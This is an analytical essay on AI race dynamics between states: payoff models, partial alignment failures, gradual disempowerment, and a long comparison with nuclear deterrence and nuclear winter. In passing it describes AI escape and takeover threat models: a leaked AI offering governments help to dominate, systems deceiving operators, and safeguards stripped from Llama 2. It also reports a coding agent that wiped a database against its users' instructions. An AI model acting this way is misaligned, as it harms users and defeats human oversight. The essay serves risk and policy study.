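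In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) responded to the debate over the proposal. The proposal's premise is that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, and the practical task is to make mistakes less likely. Inspections would help, and they could also show that both sides were keeping to a pause, so deterrence may need much of the same openness as an agreement to pause.

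### When the two sides believe different things

The Roussel model treats *C* as a fact known to both states, and the RAND model assumes that both countries judge the risks and benefits alike. Real governments act on what they believe, and they may be wrong about *C* or about each other.

With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the equal rivals in the Roussel model both race if they believe that *C* is 1, and each expects a payoff of 0.28. If *C* is really 10, the true expected payoff is −1.08 each, when they could have had 0.50 each by pausing.

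Suppose that State A believes *C* is 3 and State B believes it is 1. B races whatever A does. A would have paused alongside a rival that also believed *C* was 3, but if it knows what B believes, it races too. If A believed *C* was 10, it would pause even though B was racing, but B would then probably win, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 15 to 12 per cent. A less worried state can therefore cause a more worried one to race, and if the more worried state refuses, it still faces most of the risk.

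Two equally worried states can also race by mistake. If both believe *C* is 3 but each thinks the other believes it is 1, each expects the other to race, so it races too. They could have paused if each had known what the other believed.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This is good evidence that more people take the danger seriously, but they may now think a catastrophe is more likely without thinking it would be any worse. Most of the evidence also concerns researchers, the public and Western governments. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but outsiders can't easily tell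 how much this means.

A government can't settle the matter by announcing that it is afraid. If *C* is 1, a state that intends to race can raise its expected payoff from 0.28 to 0.57 by persuading its rival to pause, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Its rival will probably judge it more by what it builds than by what it says, but actions can mislead too, because a state that speeds up only as a precaution may convince its rival that mutual restraint was never possible.

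## Partial failures and harms that fall unequally

The calculations so far assume that every alignment failure is a catastrophe for everyone. Real failures could be much smaller or hurt some people far more than others. A state that expects to escape most of the damage has less reason to hold back.

### How far control can fail

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard the harm is to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, which is roughly the US government's threshold for classing a cyberattack on data as a national event in its risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

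The researchers reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. Four ended in extinction, and the others included pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure. The researchers did not estimate probabilities, so these numbers do not show how likely each outcome is.

Only strict loss of control fits the no-winner argument exactly, because it harms everyone and gives the builder no advantage over its rival. The scale measures total damage but not who suffers it, and it excludes a slow loss of human influence as too uncertain. Both omissions matter in a race because a state can come out ahead if others bear the damage or if the harm arrives long after the victory.

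### A contained accident

After a contained accident, the builder usually keeps its lead, and the harm falls on whoever happens to be exposed, such as an outside company in the Hugging Face incident. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's working database after its users had told it not to change anything. A state that expects superintelligence to bring supremacy will not give up the race over accidents like these, so the no-winner claim fails. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests the same, describing a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

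An accident that lets the system itself escape is different because the builder would lose its lead, and the race might have no winner even if nobody died. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) warns that a leaked AGI would give criminals and hostile states the expertise in which the United States and its allies now lead. Users would soon strip out its safeguards, as was done for about 200 dollars with Llama 2, a model that Meta released openly. The system might even leak itself. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a misaligned AI could send its code to governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world.

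### A system that serves its builder

Alignment always means alignment with somebody. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a system could serve one group faithfully and give no weight to anyone else's interests. If that group is the government that built the system, the government's engineers will regard it as a success even if it wrecks another country's economy, and the government will have won at other people's expense.

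Alignment can also be partial. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a possible "worst of both worlds", in which a system obeys well enough for someone to misuse it catastrophically but not well enough to rule out an AI takeover. A victory may also be temporary, because a system that shares its government's goals when deployed might keep pursuing them after voters elect a government with different ones.

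### How the incentive to race returns

The break-even formula needs one more outcome to cover such cases. Let *f* be the share of alignment failures that are only partial, and let *K* be what the builder has left after a partial failure, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. All other failures are catastrophes. If the rival's system would certainly be safe, winning is now worse than losing when

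*p* > *W* / (1 + *C* − *f*(*K* + *C*))

Suppose that *W* is 1, *C* is 10 and *K* is 0.5. The break-even probability is 9.1 per cent if every failure is a catastrophe. It rises to 17 per cent if half of failures are partial, 38 per cent if four in five are, and 65 per cent if nine in ten are.

Much of this increase reflects the smaller number of catastrophes. To isolate the effect of unequal harm, suppose two equal rivals each have a 20 per cent chance of building a misaligned system, and a world in which neither builds is worth 0.25 to each. A state that races alone is certain to win. The table compares three kinds of failure. In the last two columns, four failures in five are partial, and a partial failure leaves the two states with a combined value of −2.5. In one of these columns, each state gets −1.25. In the other, the builder gets 0.5 and its rival gets −3.

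| | Every failure is a catastrophe | Partial failures hurt both equally | Partial failures hurt mainly the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Race while the rival holds back | −1.20 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Hold back while the rival races | −2.00 | −0.60 | −0.88 |
| Both race | −1.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

If a failure harms both states equally, they are in a trust dilemma. If it mainly harms the rival, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and end up with a payoff of −0.20 instead of 0.25. The two cases differ only in how the same total harm from each failure is distributed.

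Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that even equal harm does not deter states once a race is under way. As in RAND's model, harm that both states bear equally does not affect the comparison between first and second place. Likewise, in the table, the gap between winning and losing is 0.80 in both equal-harm columns, although the danger is far greater in the first. When the loser bears most of the harm, the gap grows to 1.36, so the danger becomes a further reason to come first.

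Tan suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and sharing the winner's gains so that coming second is less bad. Either would be hard to enforce against a superpower, especially one that had just gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### Countries outside the race

A country that builds no frontier AI cannot win the race, but a failure can still harm it. Whether it should support the race depends partly on how much it expects the winner to share. Suppose a safe win by somebody else would be worth 0.5 to it, and failures would hurt it as much as they hurt the rival in the last column of the table. It should then prefer that nobody builds superintelligence if the risk of misalignment is above about 5 per cent, whereas a state racing alone would accept a risk of up to 29 per cent. Between those figures, the builder has good reason to go ahead, and the outside country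 has good reason to object but no direct way to stop it. If the winner would share nothing, the outside country should object even to a race that was certain to be safe.

Better defences also make the harm unequal. A state with secure power grids and capable AI guarding its networks might lose little in an accident that crippled a poorer country. Suppose, in the middle column of the table, that one state's defences leave it at −0.5 instead of −1.25 after a partial failure. Racing alone is then worth 0.32 to that state, which is more than mutual restraint. Governments should still protect their power grids, but a state that trusts its defences has more reason to race. That trust would be misplaced if the failure were a superintelligence able to overpower every military.

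### Losers in the winning country

A government can also win the race while most of its citizens lose. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat foreign armies would give the people who control it the same advantage over their compatriots. Control might rest with a company, the head of the project or one part of the security establishment. Someone attempting a coup today needs soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders, but a perfectly obedient AI would not refuse. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Choosing those principles would take time and public debate, and a hurried, secret project would allow little of either.

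Such principles would also make the system harder to correct. Many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can change its goals if something goes wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that anyone able to do this could also redirect the system towards harmful ends. A system that resisted such misuse might also resist correction if its principles were mistaken.

They argue more generally that many alignment techniques make an AI takeover less likely but catastrophic misuse by people more likely. A group cannot use AI to carry out a long plan for seizing power unless the AI reliably does what the group wants. A system aligned with everybody's interests could in principle avoid both dangers, although someone with enough access might retrain it. Less competition between developers would probably reduce both risks.

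An ordinary citizen may therefore have less to gain from a national victory than the government does. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a citizen if power remains accountable but only 0.1 if a small group seizes it, and there is a 40 per cent chance of such a seizure. The win is then worth 0.64 on average. If *C* is 10 and a rival's victory is worth nothing to either the citizen or the people in charge, the break-even probability is 6 per cent for the citizen and 9.1 per cent for the people in charge. The difference would shrink if AI were less powerful, because the courts, the legislature and the army could still resist a takeover.

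### A slow loss of human influence

Citizens could also lose their influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff the administration. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and use machines to keep order. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

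People could lose power to AI even if every system followed its instructions, so aligning each system would not solve the problem. In a mild version, people live comfortably but decide very little. In an extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps to explain how people might lose control without noticing. Control requires setting goals, sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and any of these can fail separately. A government might still be able to switch off the systems running its economy but understand them too poorly to know when it should.

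Competition between states would speed up the process. A country that keeps people in charge of defence and economic planning may fall behind one that hands these tasks to AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have lost the most influence. The country that builds the AI therefore gains an advantage over its rival for a time, perhaps for decades. The claim that the race has no winner becomes true only later, if the winning state no longer serves any human interest, and a government that faces an election in two years has little reason to plan for that.

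*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues while people lose their influence, though mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt it. In the early stages, people would also still have the power to tax AI profits or insist that humans make important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues recommend both measures but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and states will try harder to get round a rule the more value it sacrifices. Redistributing AI profits could also make people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them.

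### Whether accidents work as warnings

Small failures might help prevent large ones. A serious but limited accident could convince both governments that the danger is real and make mutual restraint easier. The Hugging Face incident had some of this effect on Amodei, who cited it when he called for slower progress.

The blog post *Warning shots* argues that governments may act without a deadly accident. Minor incidents and public campaigns can draw attention to the risk, and politicians have an unusually strong reason to respond because a single AI disaster could kill them too. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons could be before anyone had detonated one. A reader replied that most people's beliefs about AI are emotional, so changing them would take something vivid, which could be a realistic fictional scenario.

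A frightening accident might not lead to restraint. To do so, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, it would have to happen early enough and be sudden and surprising. People would also have to blame AI and turn against further development, and a workable policy would have to be ready. An AI-assisted pandemic might not meet these conditions, because investigators might disagree about its origin, as they still do about COVID-19's, and AI would probably help to fight the disease. After a major cyberattack, governments would probably buy more AI for defence. A startling display of AI weapons might worry only the governments without them.

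Tan expects limited disasters to have no effect on the race, because they leave the prize as large as before. That makes sense if each state is sure its rival will keep racing anyway. But an accident that both sides witnessed could change what each expects of the other, and in a trust dilemma that may be enough for both to stop.

Repeated accidents could instead teach states to accept them. Every time engineers contain one, officials have more reason to think engineers will contain the next. Rendall and colleagues say decades without a nuclear war have made states similarly complacent, so that they behave as if deterrence will never fail. Exaggerating minor incidents could make complacency about AI worse, and Stix and colleagues worry that it will lead officials to see loss of control as a remote and speculative threat.

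Two opponents of superintelligence also warn against relying on a disaster to change minds. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it a fantasy that smaller disasters will bring easy support for AI safety. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that even a fairly clear warning might lead to a half-hearted response, or one that backfires, as with COVID.

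The effect of an accident on the race would also depend on whom it hurt. If the victims were mainly in a third country, neither leading state would have much new reason to stop. If they were mainly in the rival's country, the state that built the system might conclude that it could tolerate another accident.

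## How nuclear war came to be seen as unwinnable

People who call the AI race unwinnable often cite nuclear war, because rival governments have agreed that nobody could win one. The United States and the Soviet Union said so jointly in 1985, when they had little trust in each other. Their military planners had at first assumed that a nuclear war could be won.

### Plans for victory

For four years after 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its planners saw them as a more powerful way to bomb cities. In May 1949 a committee led by the air force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but doubted that this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender. Dropshot, another plan from that year, was for a long war that would combine about 300 atomic bombs with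 conventional forces and end in the occupation of the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and both countries had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s. By 1961 the American war plan called for using more than 3,000 nuclear weapons and would have killed hundreds of millions of people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still told President Kennedy that the plan should allow the United States to prevail, though they warned that some Soviet weapons would get through.

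A leader who publicly doubted that victory was possible risked political trouble. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, warned that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. His rivals in the Kremlin insisted that only capitalism would perish, and he retracted the remark within weeks.

### What retaliation changed

The idea of victory became much harder to defend once both sides had second-strike forces, weapons that could survive a surprise attack and hit back. American missile submarines began patrols in 1960, and the Soviet Union had a comparable force by the early 1970s. Soviet weapons could not destroy the American submarines at sea, even though President Ronald Reagan said in March 1983 that they could now destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground. The Los Angeles Times printed his speech as *Address on Defense and National Security*.

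The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that the United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, besides bomber bases and command posts. Each target would need two or three warheads, so a convincing first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. Perhaps 10 to 40 per cent of the missile silos would survive anyway, along with most of the submarines at sea. If the victim kept only a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal, it could still fire 500 warheads, more than one for every large city in the attacker's country.

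In October 1981, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said that only someone who had decided to commit suicide could start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it, because retaliation would be inevitable.

But retaliation requires the victim to decide to retaliate. A country that had lost its missiles but kept its cities might surrender rather than fire its remaining weapons and lose the cities too. An attacker could gamble on that. Atmospheric research then suggested that the attacker might be ruined even if the victim did surrender.

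### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling of the earth's surface caused by smoke from the fires of a nuclear war. It would happen in five steps:

1. The heat of the explosions sets cities alight, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and buildings. In still air, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in wind from all sides and burns nearly everything.
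2. The fires produce black soot, and the rising hot air carries it upwards. Sunlight warms the soot and can lift it further.
3. Rain soon washes out smoke in the lower atmosphere. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world.
4. The soot absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground, so the land cools within days.
5. Crops fail because of the cold and the dark, including in countries that took no part in the war.

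Nuclear tests had caused no such cooling. Sagan explained that governments had spread them over many years and held them above deserts, coral atolls and tundra, where there was almost nothing to burn.

The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon" (1982). They estimated that it would cut midday sunlight at least by half and possibly more than a hundredfold, but did not calculate how cold the earth would become. That calculation came the following year in *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, 1983), usually called TTAPS after its authors' initials. In many of its simulated wars of several thousand megatons, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, or about 80 Hiroshima bombs.)

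The most surprising result was that even a much smaller war could keep land temperatures below freezing for months. This could happen if 1,000 warheads with a total yield of 100 megatons hit 100 city centres, an attack that would have used less than 1 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. Sagan inferred a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, beyond which the effects would quickly become catastrophic.

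The TTAPS model, however, tracked smoke only vertically, so it left out the winds that carry heat from the oceans to the land. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model and found milder cooling, closer to the change from summer to autumn. They saw no real prospect of human extinction and no plausible threshold for climatic catastrophe, though they still thought that failed harvests could endanger large numbers of people in countries outside the war.

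Research on nuclear winter faded with the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan dropped 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other's cities. They assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would rise high into the atmosphere. In their model, the world cooled by about 1.25 °C on average, and the cooling lasted for years. Sagan estimated the cooling after the 1815 eruption of Tambora at 1 °C, and frosts the next year were so severe that people in Europe and America called it the year without a summer.

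Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would starve. The table gives four of their scenarios.

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
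| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, hunger threatens many more people than the explosions kill. The hunger figures assume that countries stop trading food, and would be lower if exporters kept selling. The change in climate could also do more damage to countries that stayed out of the war than to those that fought it. In another of the India–Pakistan scenarios, food production fell by between 30 and 86 per cent in the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear powers far from the equator, but by less than 10 per cent in India and Pakistan.

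### The dispute over soot

All these results depend on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which nobody knows. A 2018 study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same kind of war between India and Pakistan and found negligible effects on the climate, because little of the soot from its simulated fire rose high enough. Robock and colleagues objected that the area it burned had too little fuel to represent a dense city. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite measurements of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 that rose far into the stratosphere. These measurements confirm that sunlight can lift soot, but they don't show how much soot from a burning city would rise that high.

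The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no models, but it set out four scenarios for others to model, using 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one, and listed what they would need to find out. Modern cities contain different materials from the cities that burned in the Second World War, rubble may smother a fire or feed it, and the amount of soot that rain removes is "a major unknown". These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next, so the forecast is least certain about the effect on people, which matters most.

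The committee also thought that many earlier studies had imagined wars far larger than today's arsenals allow, and that countries would probably use about half their weapons. At a briefing reported in Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, it asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reached a similar view after reviewing the research up to 2020. It calls nuclear winter potentially the most severe consequence of a nuclear war, but describes the science as "fraught with uncertainties".

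### Ruin without retaliation

Sagan thought these findings meant that a first strike would be "tantamount to national suicide" even if the victim never fired back. Winds would carry the cold and dark to the attacker's own country, perhaps ten days after an apparent victory.

Sagan's argument is the closest nuclear parallel to the no-winner argument. Under ordinary deterrence, the damage to the attacker comes from the enemy's retaliation, and the attacker can hope the enemy won't retaliate. In Sagan's version, the attacker's own action does the damage, just as a state that loses control of a superintelligence would suffer from what it had built.

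Sagan's claim is stronger for attacks on cities than for attacks on many American missile silos. Burning a hundred cities would produce a great deal of smoke, but these silos stand among farms and brush, where there is less to burn, so attacking them might affect the climate much less. Sagan replied that other military targets, especially in Europe and Asia, are close to cities and forests. He also conceded that a country might try to stay below the threshold, and Thompson and Schneider's results suggest that there was no clear threshold.

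A government might also look for a weapon that would not harm its own country. Sagan foresaw that his findings would lead to calls for small, very accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding. Exploding several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter, which would make them "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon". A warning that a technology will destroy its user can lead to a safer version instead of restraint. For AI, that would mean more work on alignment, and a state that thought it had solved alignment would again have a reason to race.

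The Pentagon was not persuaded that fear of nuclear war's effects on the climate could replace its own forces as a deterrent. In a 1985 report to Congress, quoted by Scouras and colleagues, it agreed that nuclear war must be prevented but said that it could not "lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope". This was partly because the effect on deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed about the climate and how they would act on that belief in a crisis, and the Pentagon did not expect to be certain of either.

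### How leaders came to say it

In a radio address on 17 April 1982, Reagan said that those who govern in the nuclear age have had to recognise that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people who protested against nuclear weapons, "I'm with you" (Reagan Library, 1982), but he rejected their main demand, a freeze on the US and Soviet arsenals, because he thought it would preserve a Soviet advantage.

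Reagan's government did not change its plans to match his words. Six weeks later, the New York Times revealed Pentagon guidance that American forces should be able to prevail even in a prolonged nuclear war. That November, Reagan argued in another address that the United States had to take new steps to maintain deterrence.

He repeated the sentence to the Japanese parliament in November 1983, which the Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) incorrectly lists as the first time he said it. According to the Council for Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War*, he used it again in his 1984 State of the Union address, in a passage addressed to the Soviet people.

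On 21 November 1985, at the end of their first summit in Geneva, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, issued a joint statement containing the same words. It also said that neither side would seek military superiority. People have largely forgotten this second promise, although it was the only one that contradicted the idea of an arms race.

On 3 January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen.

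### What changed their minds

Reagan first said that nobody could win a nuclear war eighteen months before the TTAPS group announced its results on nuclear winter, so nuclear winter cannot explain why he said it. Brezhnev had said much the same thing six months before Reagan. Both were talking about a danger they already understood. Reagan had visited the American air defence headquarters in 1979 and learned, to his dismay, that it could not stop even one Soviet missile.

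Protest probably explains the timing of the 1982 address better than any discovery does. The campaign for a nuclear freeze was gaining support across the country, and in June about a million people marched in New York. Reagan was building new missiles and needed to show that he did not want to use them.

Fear of accidents and misunderstandings seems to have mattered more in late 1983. In October Reagan saw an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. About 100 million Americans watched it the following month. According to the Stimson Center, Soviet leaders were alarmed in November when NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and they ordered their spies to look for signs of a coming attack. Reagan began to appreciate how frightened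 the Soviet leaders were.

Reagan and Gorbachev both learned of nuclear winter before or soon after the Geneva summit. In a New York Times interview in February 1985, Reagan mentioned the year without a summer and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do if one volcano could do that. Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that the American and Soviet models had been "a great stimulus to us". This is good evidence that the research strengthened their resolve, but weaker evidence that they would have acted differently without it, because Gorbachev was speaking fifteen years later and had also needed to rescue a failing economy from the cost of the arms race. The Geneva statement mentions only "catastrophic consequences", not nuclear winter.

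Retaliation was therefore the main reason, and the other influences made leaders more willing to act on it. Leaders had started to say that nuclear war had no winner before the science came out. That order matters for AI because campaigners sometimes hope that one decisive piece of science will convince governments that a race has no winner.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The nuclear precedent shows that hostile governments can agree that a contest has no winner without trusting each other or settling their quarrel. They can also agree before the disaster happens, though in this case Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what a single bomb could do.

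Reagan and Gorbachev's agreement that nuclear war cannot be won demanded less than opponents of an AI race want. Nuclear weapons do their greatest harm when fired, but a government gets most of what it wants from them without firing them. It can therefore call nuclear war unwinnable and keep building weapons it hopes never to use, as Reagan did. A superintelligence is of very little use unless someone runs it, and loss of control could begin when developers build it or first run it. A government that accepted the no-winner argument would therefore have to give up the technology until somebody knew how to control it.

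Scientists had also measured the blast, heat and fallout of hundreds of nuclear tests, and could use the results to calculate what a larger bomb would do. Nobody can test a loss of control over superintelligence in this way.

Nuclear winter is a closer match to the argument about superintelligence. In *Nuclear winter*, Robock (2010) accepts that nobody can test the theory in the real world, but points to natural events that resemble parts of it, such as volcanic eruptions, forest fires and dust storms on Mars. Today's misbehaving AI agents provide similar partial evidence about superintelligence. However, a large cloud of soot obeys the same physical laws as a small one, and the dispute over nuclear winter is mainly about quantities. With AI, researchers also disagree about whether the mechanism would operate at all.

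Forecasts of the cooling that would follow a nuclear war changed between 1983 and 2018. When Thompson and Schneider found milder cooling, a nuclear war was still unwinnable, because retaliation alone was enough to make it so. If researchers learned to align a superintelligence reliably, the argument that an AI race has no winner would have no second reason like this to support it.

### What happened to the weapons

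Agreement that nobody could win did not end the competition. The world's stockpile reached its peak of about 70,000 weapons around the time of the Geneva statement. In 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a far-reaching disarmament deal at Reykjavik, which failed, as Klein (2026), in *When Reagan and Gorbachev Nearly Abolished Nuclear Weapons*, puts it, over a single word. (The word was "laboratory", to which Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's research on missile defence.)

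Large arms reductions followed. A 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range forces. 19FortyFive's *Quote of the Day By Ronald Reagan* credits the Geneva statement with helping to prepare the way for both. The statement probably helped, but the second treaty came as the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is hard to separate the statement's effect from that of the rivalry ending.

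The reductions have not lasted everywhere. China's stockpile has grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion over ten years. In March 2026 France, another of the five signatories of the 2022 statement, announced that it would enlarge its arsenal for the first time in decades, according to Rethinking Security's *The dangerous logic of europeanizing nuclear deterrence* (2026). None of this breaks the promise, because a state can believe nuclear war is unwinnable and still want more weapons to deter one.

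The best chance to avoid the arms race came at its start. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international agency control uranium mining and other dangerous activities. Under the plan, as Brown recounts, the United States would scrap its arsenal once the agency was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed.

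In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall, a political scientist and one of the three opponents of racing who wrote about its triple risk, asks why nuclear weapons were not brought under international control. Many leading scientists wanted such control, but according to Rendall's summary of the article, President Truman was only half persuaded of the danger and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the threat, armies and alliances had come to depend on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but by the time people agree that it is dangerous, it has become hard to remove.

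Rendall's second explanation is that each government gets the benefits of deterrence and passes most of the danger on to later generations. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer while making the next one far worse. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president faces a risk of about 4 per cent over a four-year term and may think that tolerable, but the risk over a century is 63 per cent.

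It is unclear whether AI fits this pattern. Rendall doubts the common view that superintelligence is a danger humanity passes through once, and that successful alignment would end it. Alignment may be long and untidy, and an aligned system may not stay aligned. He borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A company or government that cares mainly about the near future would be tempted to climb one more rung every time.

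## Why national security institutions give loss of control little weight

In January 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) adopted a new AI strategy. In the memo announcing it, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, the department told commanders that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins" and that they had to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment may have meant something modest here, such as a planning tool that does what its operators want, but this ranking is still the reverse of the one in the no-winner argument. Critics of racing have several explanations for why security institutions tend to rank the risks this way.

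### A danger without a precedent

No superintelligence has escaped human control, and most people know the idea only from films. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric.

Security specialists sometimes compare warnings about loss of control to science fiction. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls AI 2027 "speculative science fiction". According to Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), Pentagon officials answered comparisons with Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, by promising that a person would always have the final say over lethal force. Richard Danzig replied that by the time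 a decision reached that person, it would probably be too late. Proponents of the no-winner argument invite the comparison with fiction, since AI 2027 is a story and Tegmark quoted the film *WarGames*.

But some officials have taken equally strange ideas very seriously. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, reports that after ChatGPT's release, many people in Biden-era Washington came to believe that AGI might be close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that China must not get it first, and disbelief in superintelligence cannot explain that conclusion.

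RAND has tried to give officials a substitute for experience. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which participants play the president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. They assess what the attack means for the United States and recommend a response. RAND had run the exercise four times by October 2025, nine months before real agents attacked Hugging Face on a much smaller scale.

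### Planning for enemies

Armed forces and intelligence agencies exist mainly to deal with hostile people. Danzig told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence", and in his report for CNAS he asked the military to shift some of the "immense energy" it spends preparing for malevolence to planning for accidents.

Even analysts who take AGI seriously tend to think in terms of enemies. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could produce wonder weapons, shift the balance of power, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as an agent in its own right and make the world less stable. Only the problem of AI acting as an agent concerns loss of control, while the others are mostly about what people would do with AI, or to each other because of it. According to Phenomenal World's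 *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the main complaint Washington's security experts made about Trump's technology policy in 2025 was that he had let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China.

The military plans for accidents with its own equipment. It fits nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use, and it trains submarine crews to handle reactor faults. A misaligned AI would also be the military's own equipment, but it would behave like an enemy and try to deceive its operators, so safety engineers and intelligence officers could each reasonably regard it as the other's job.

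### A poor fit with arms control

Governments do have a way of managing dangers they share with an enemy, which is arms control. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, thinks it offers only limited guidance. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives five reasons:

1. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads. They cannot count algorithms, and it is harder still to discover everything a given algorithm can do.
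2. The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, but the same AI model can serve both scientific research and war.
3. Arms control dealt chiefly with states that threatened each other. AI also brings threats from terrorists and from misaligned systems.
4. In the United States, competing companies develop AI, so governments cannot manage the risks by themselves.
5. Nuclear negotiators basically knew what a bomb would do, while experts on AI disagree about whether it will take decades to spread or produce superintelligence within a few years.

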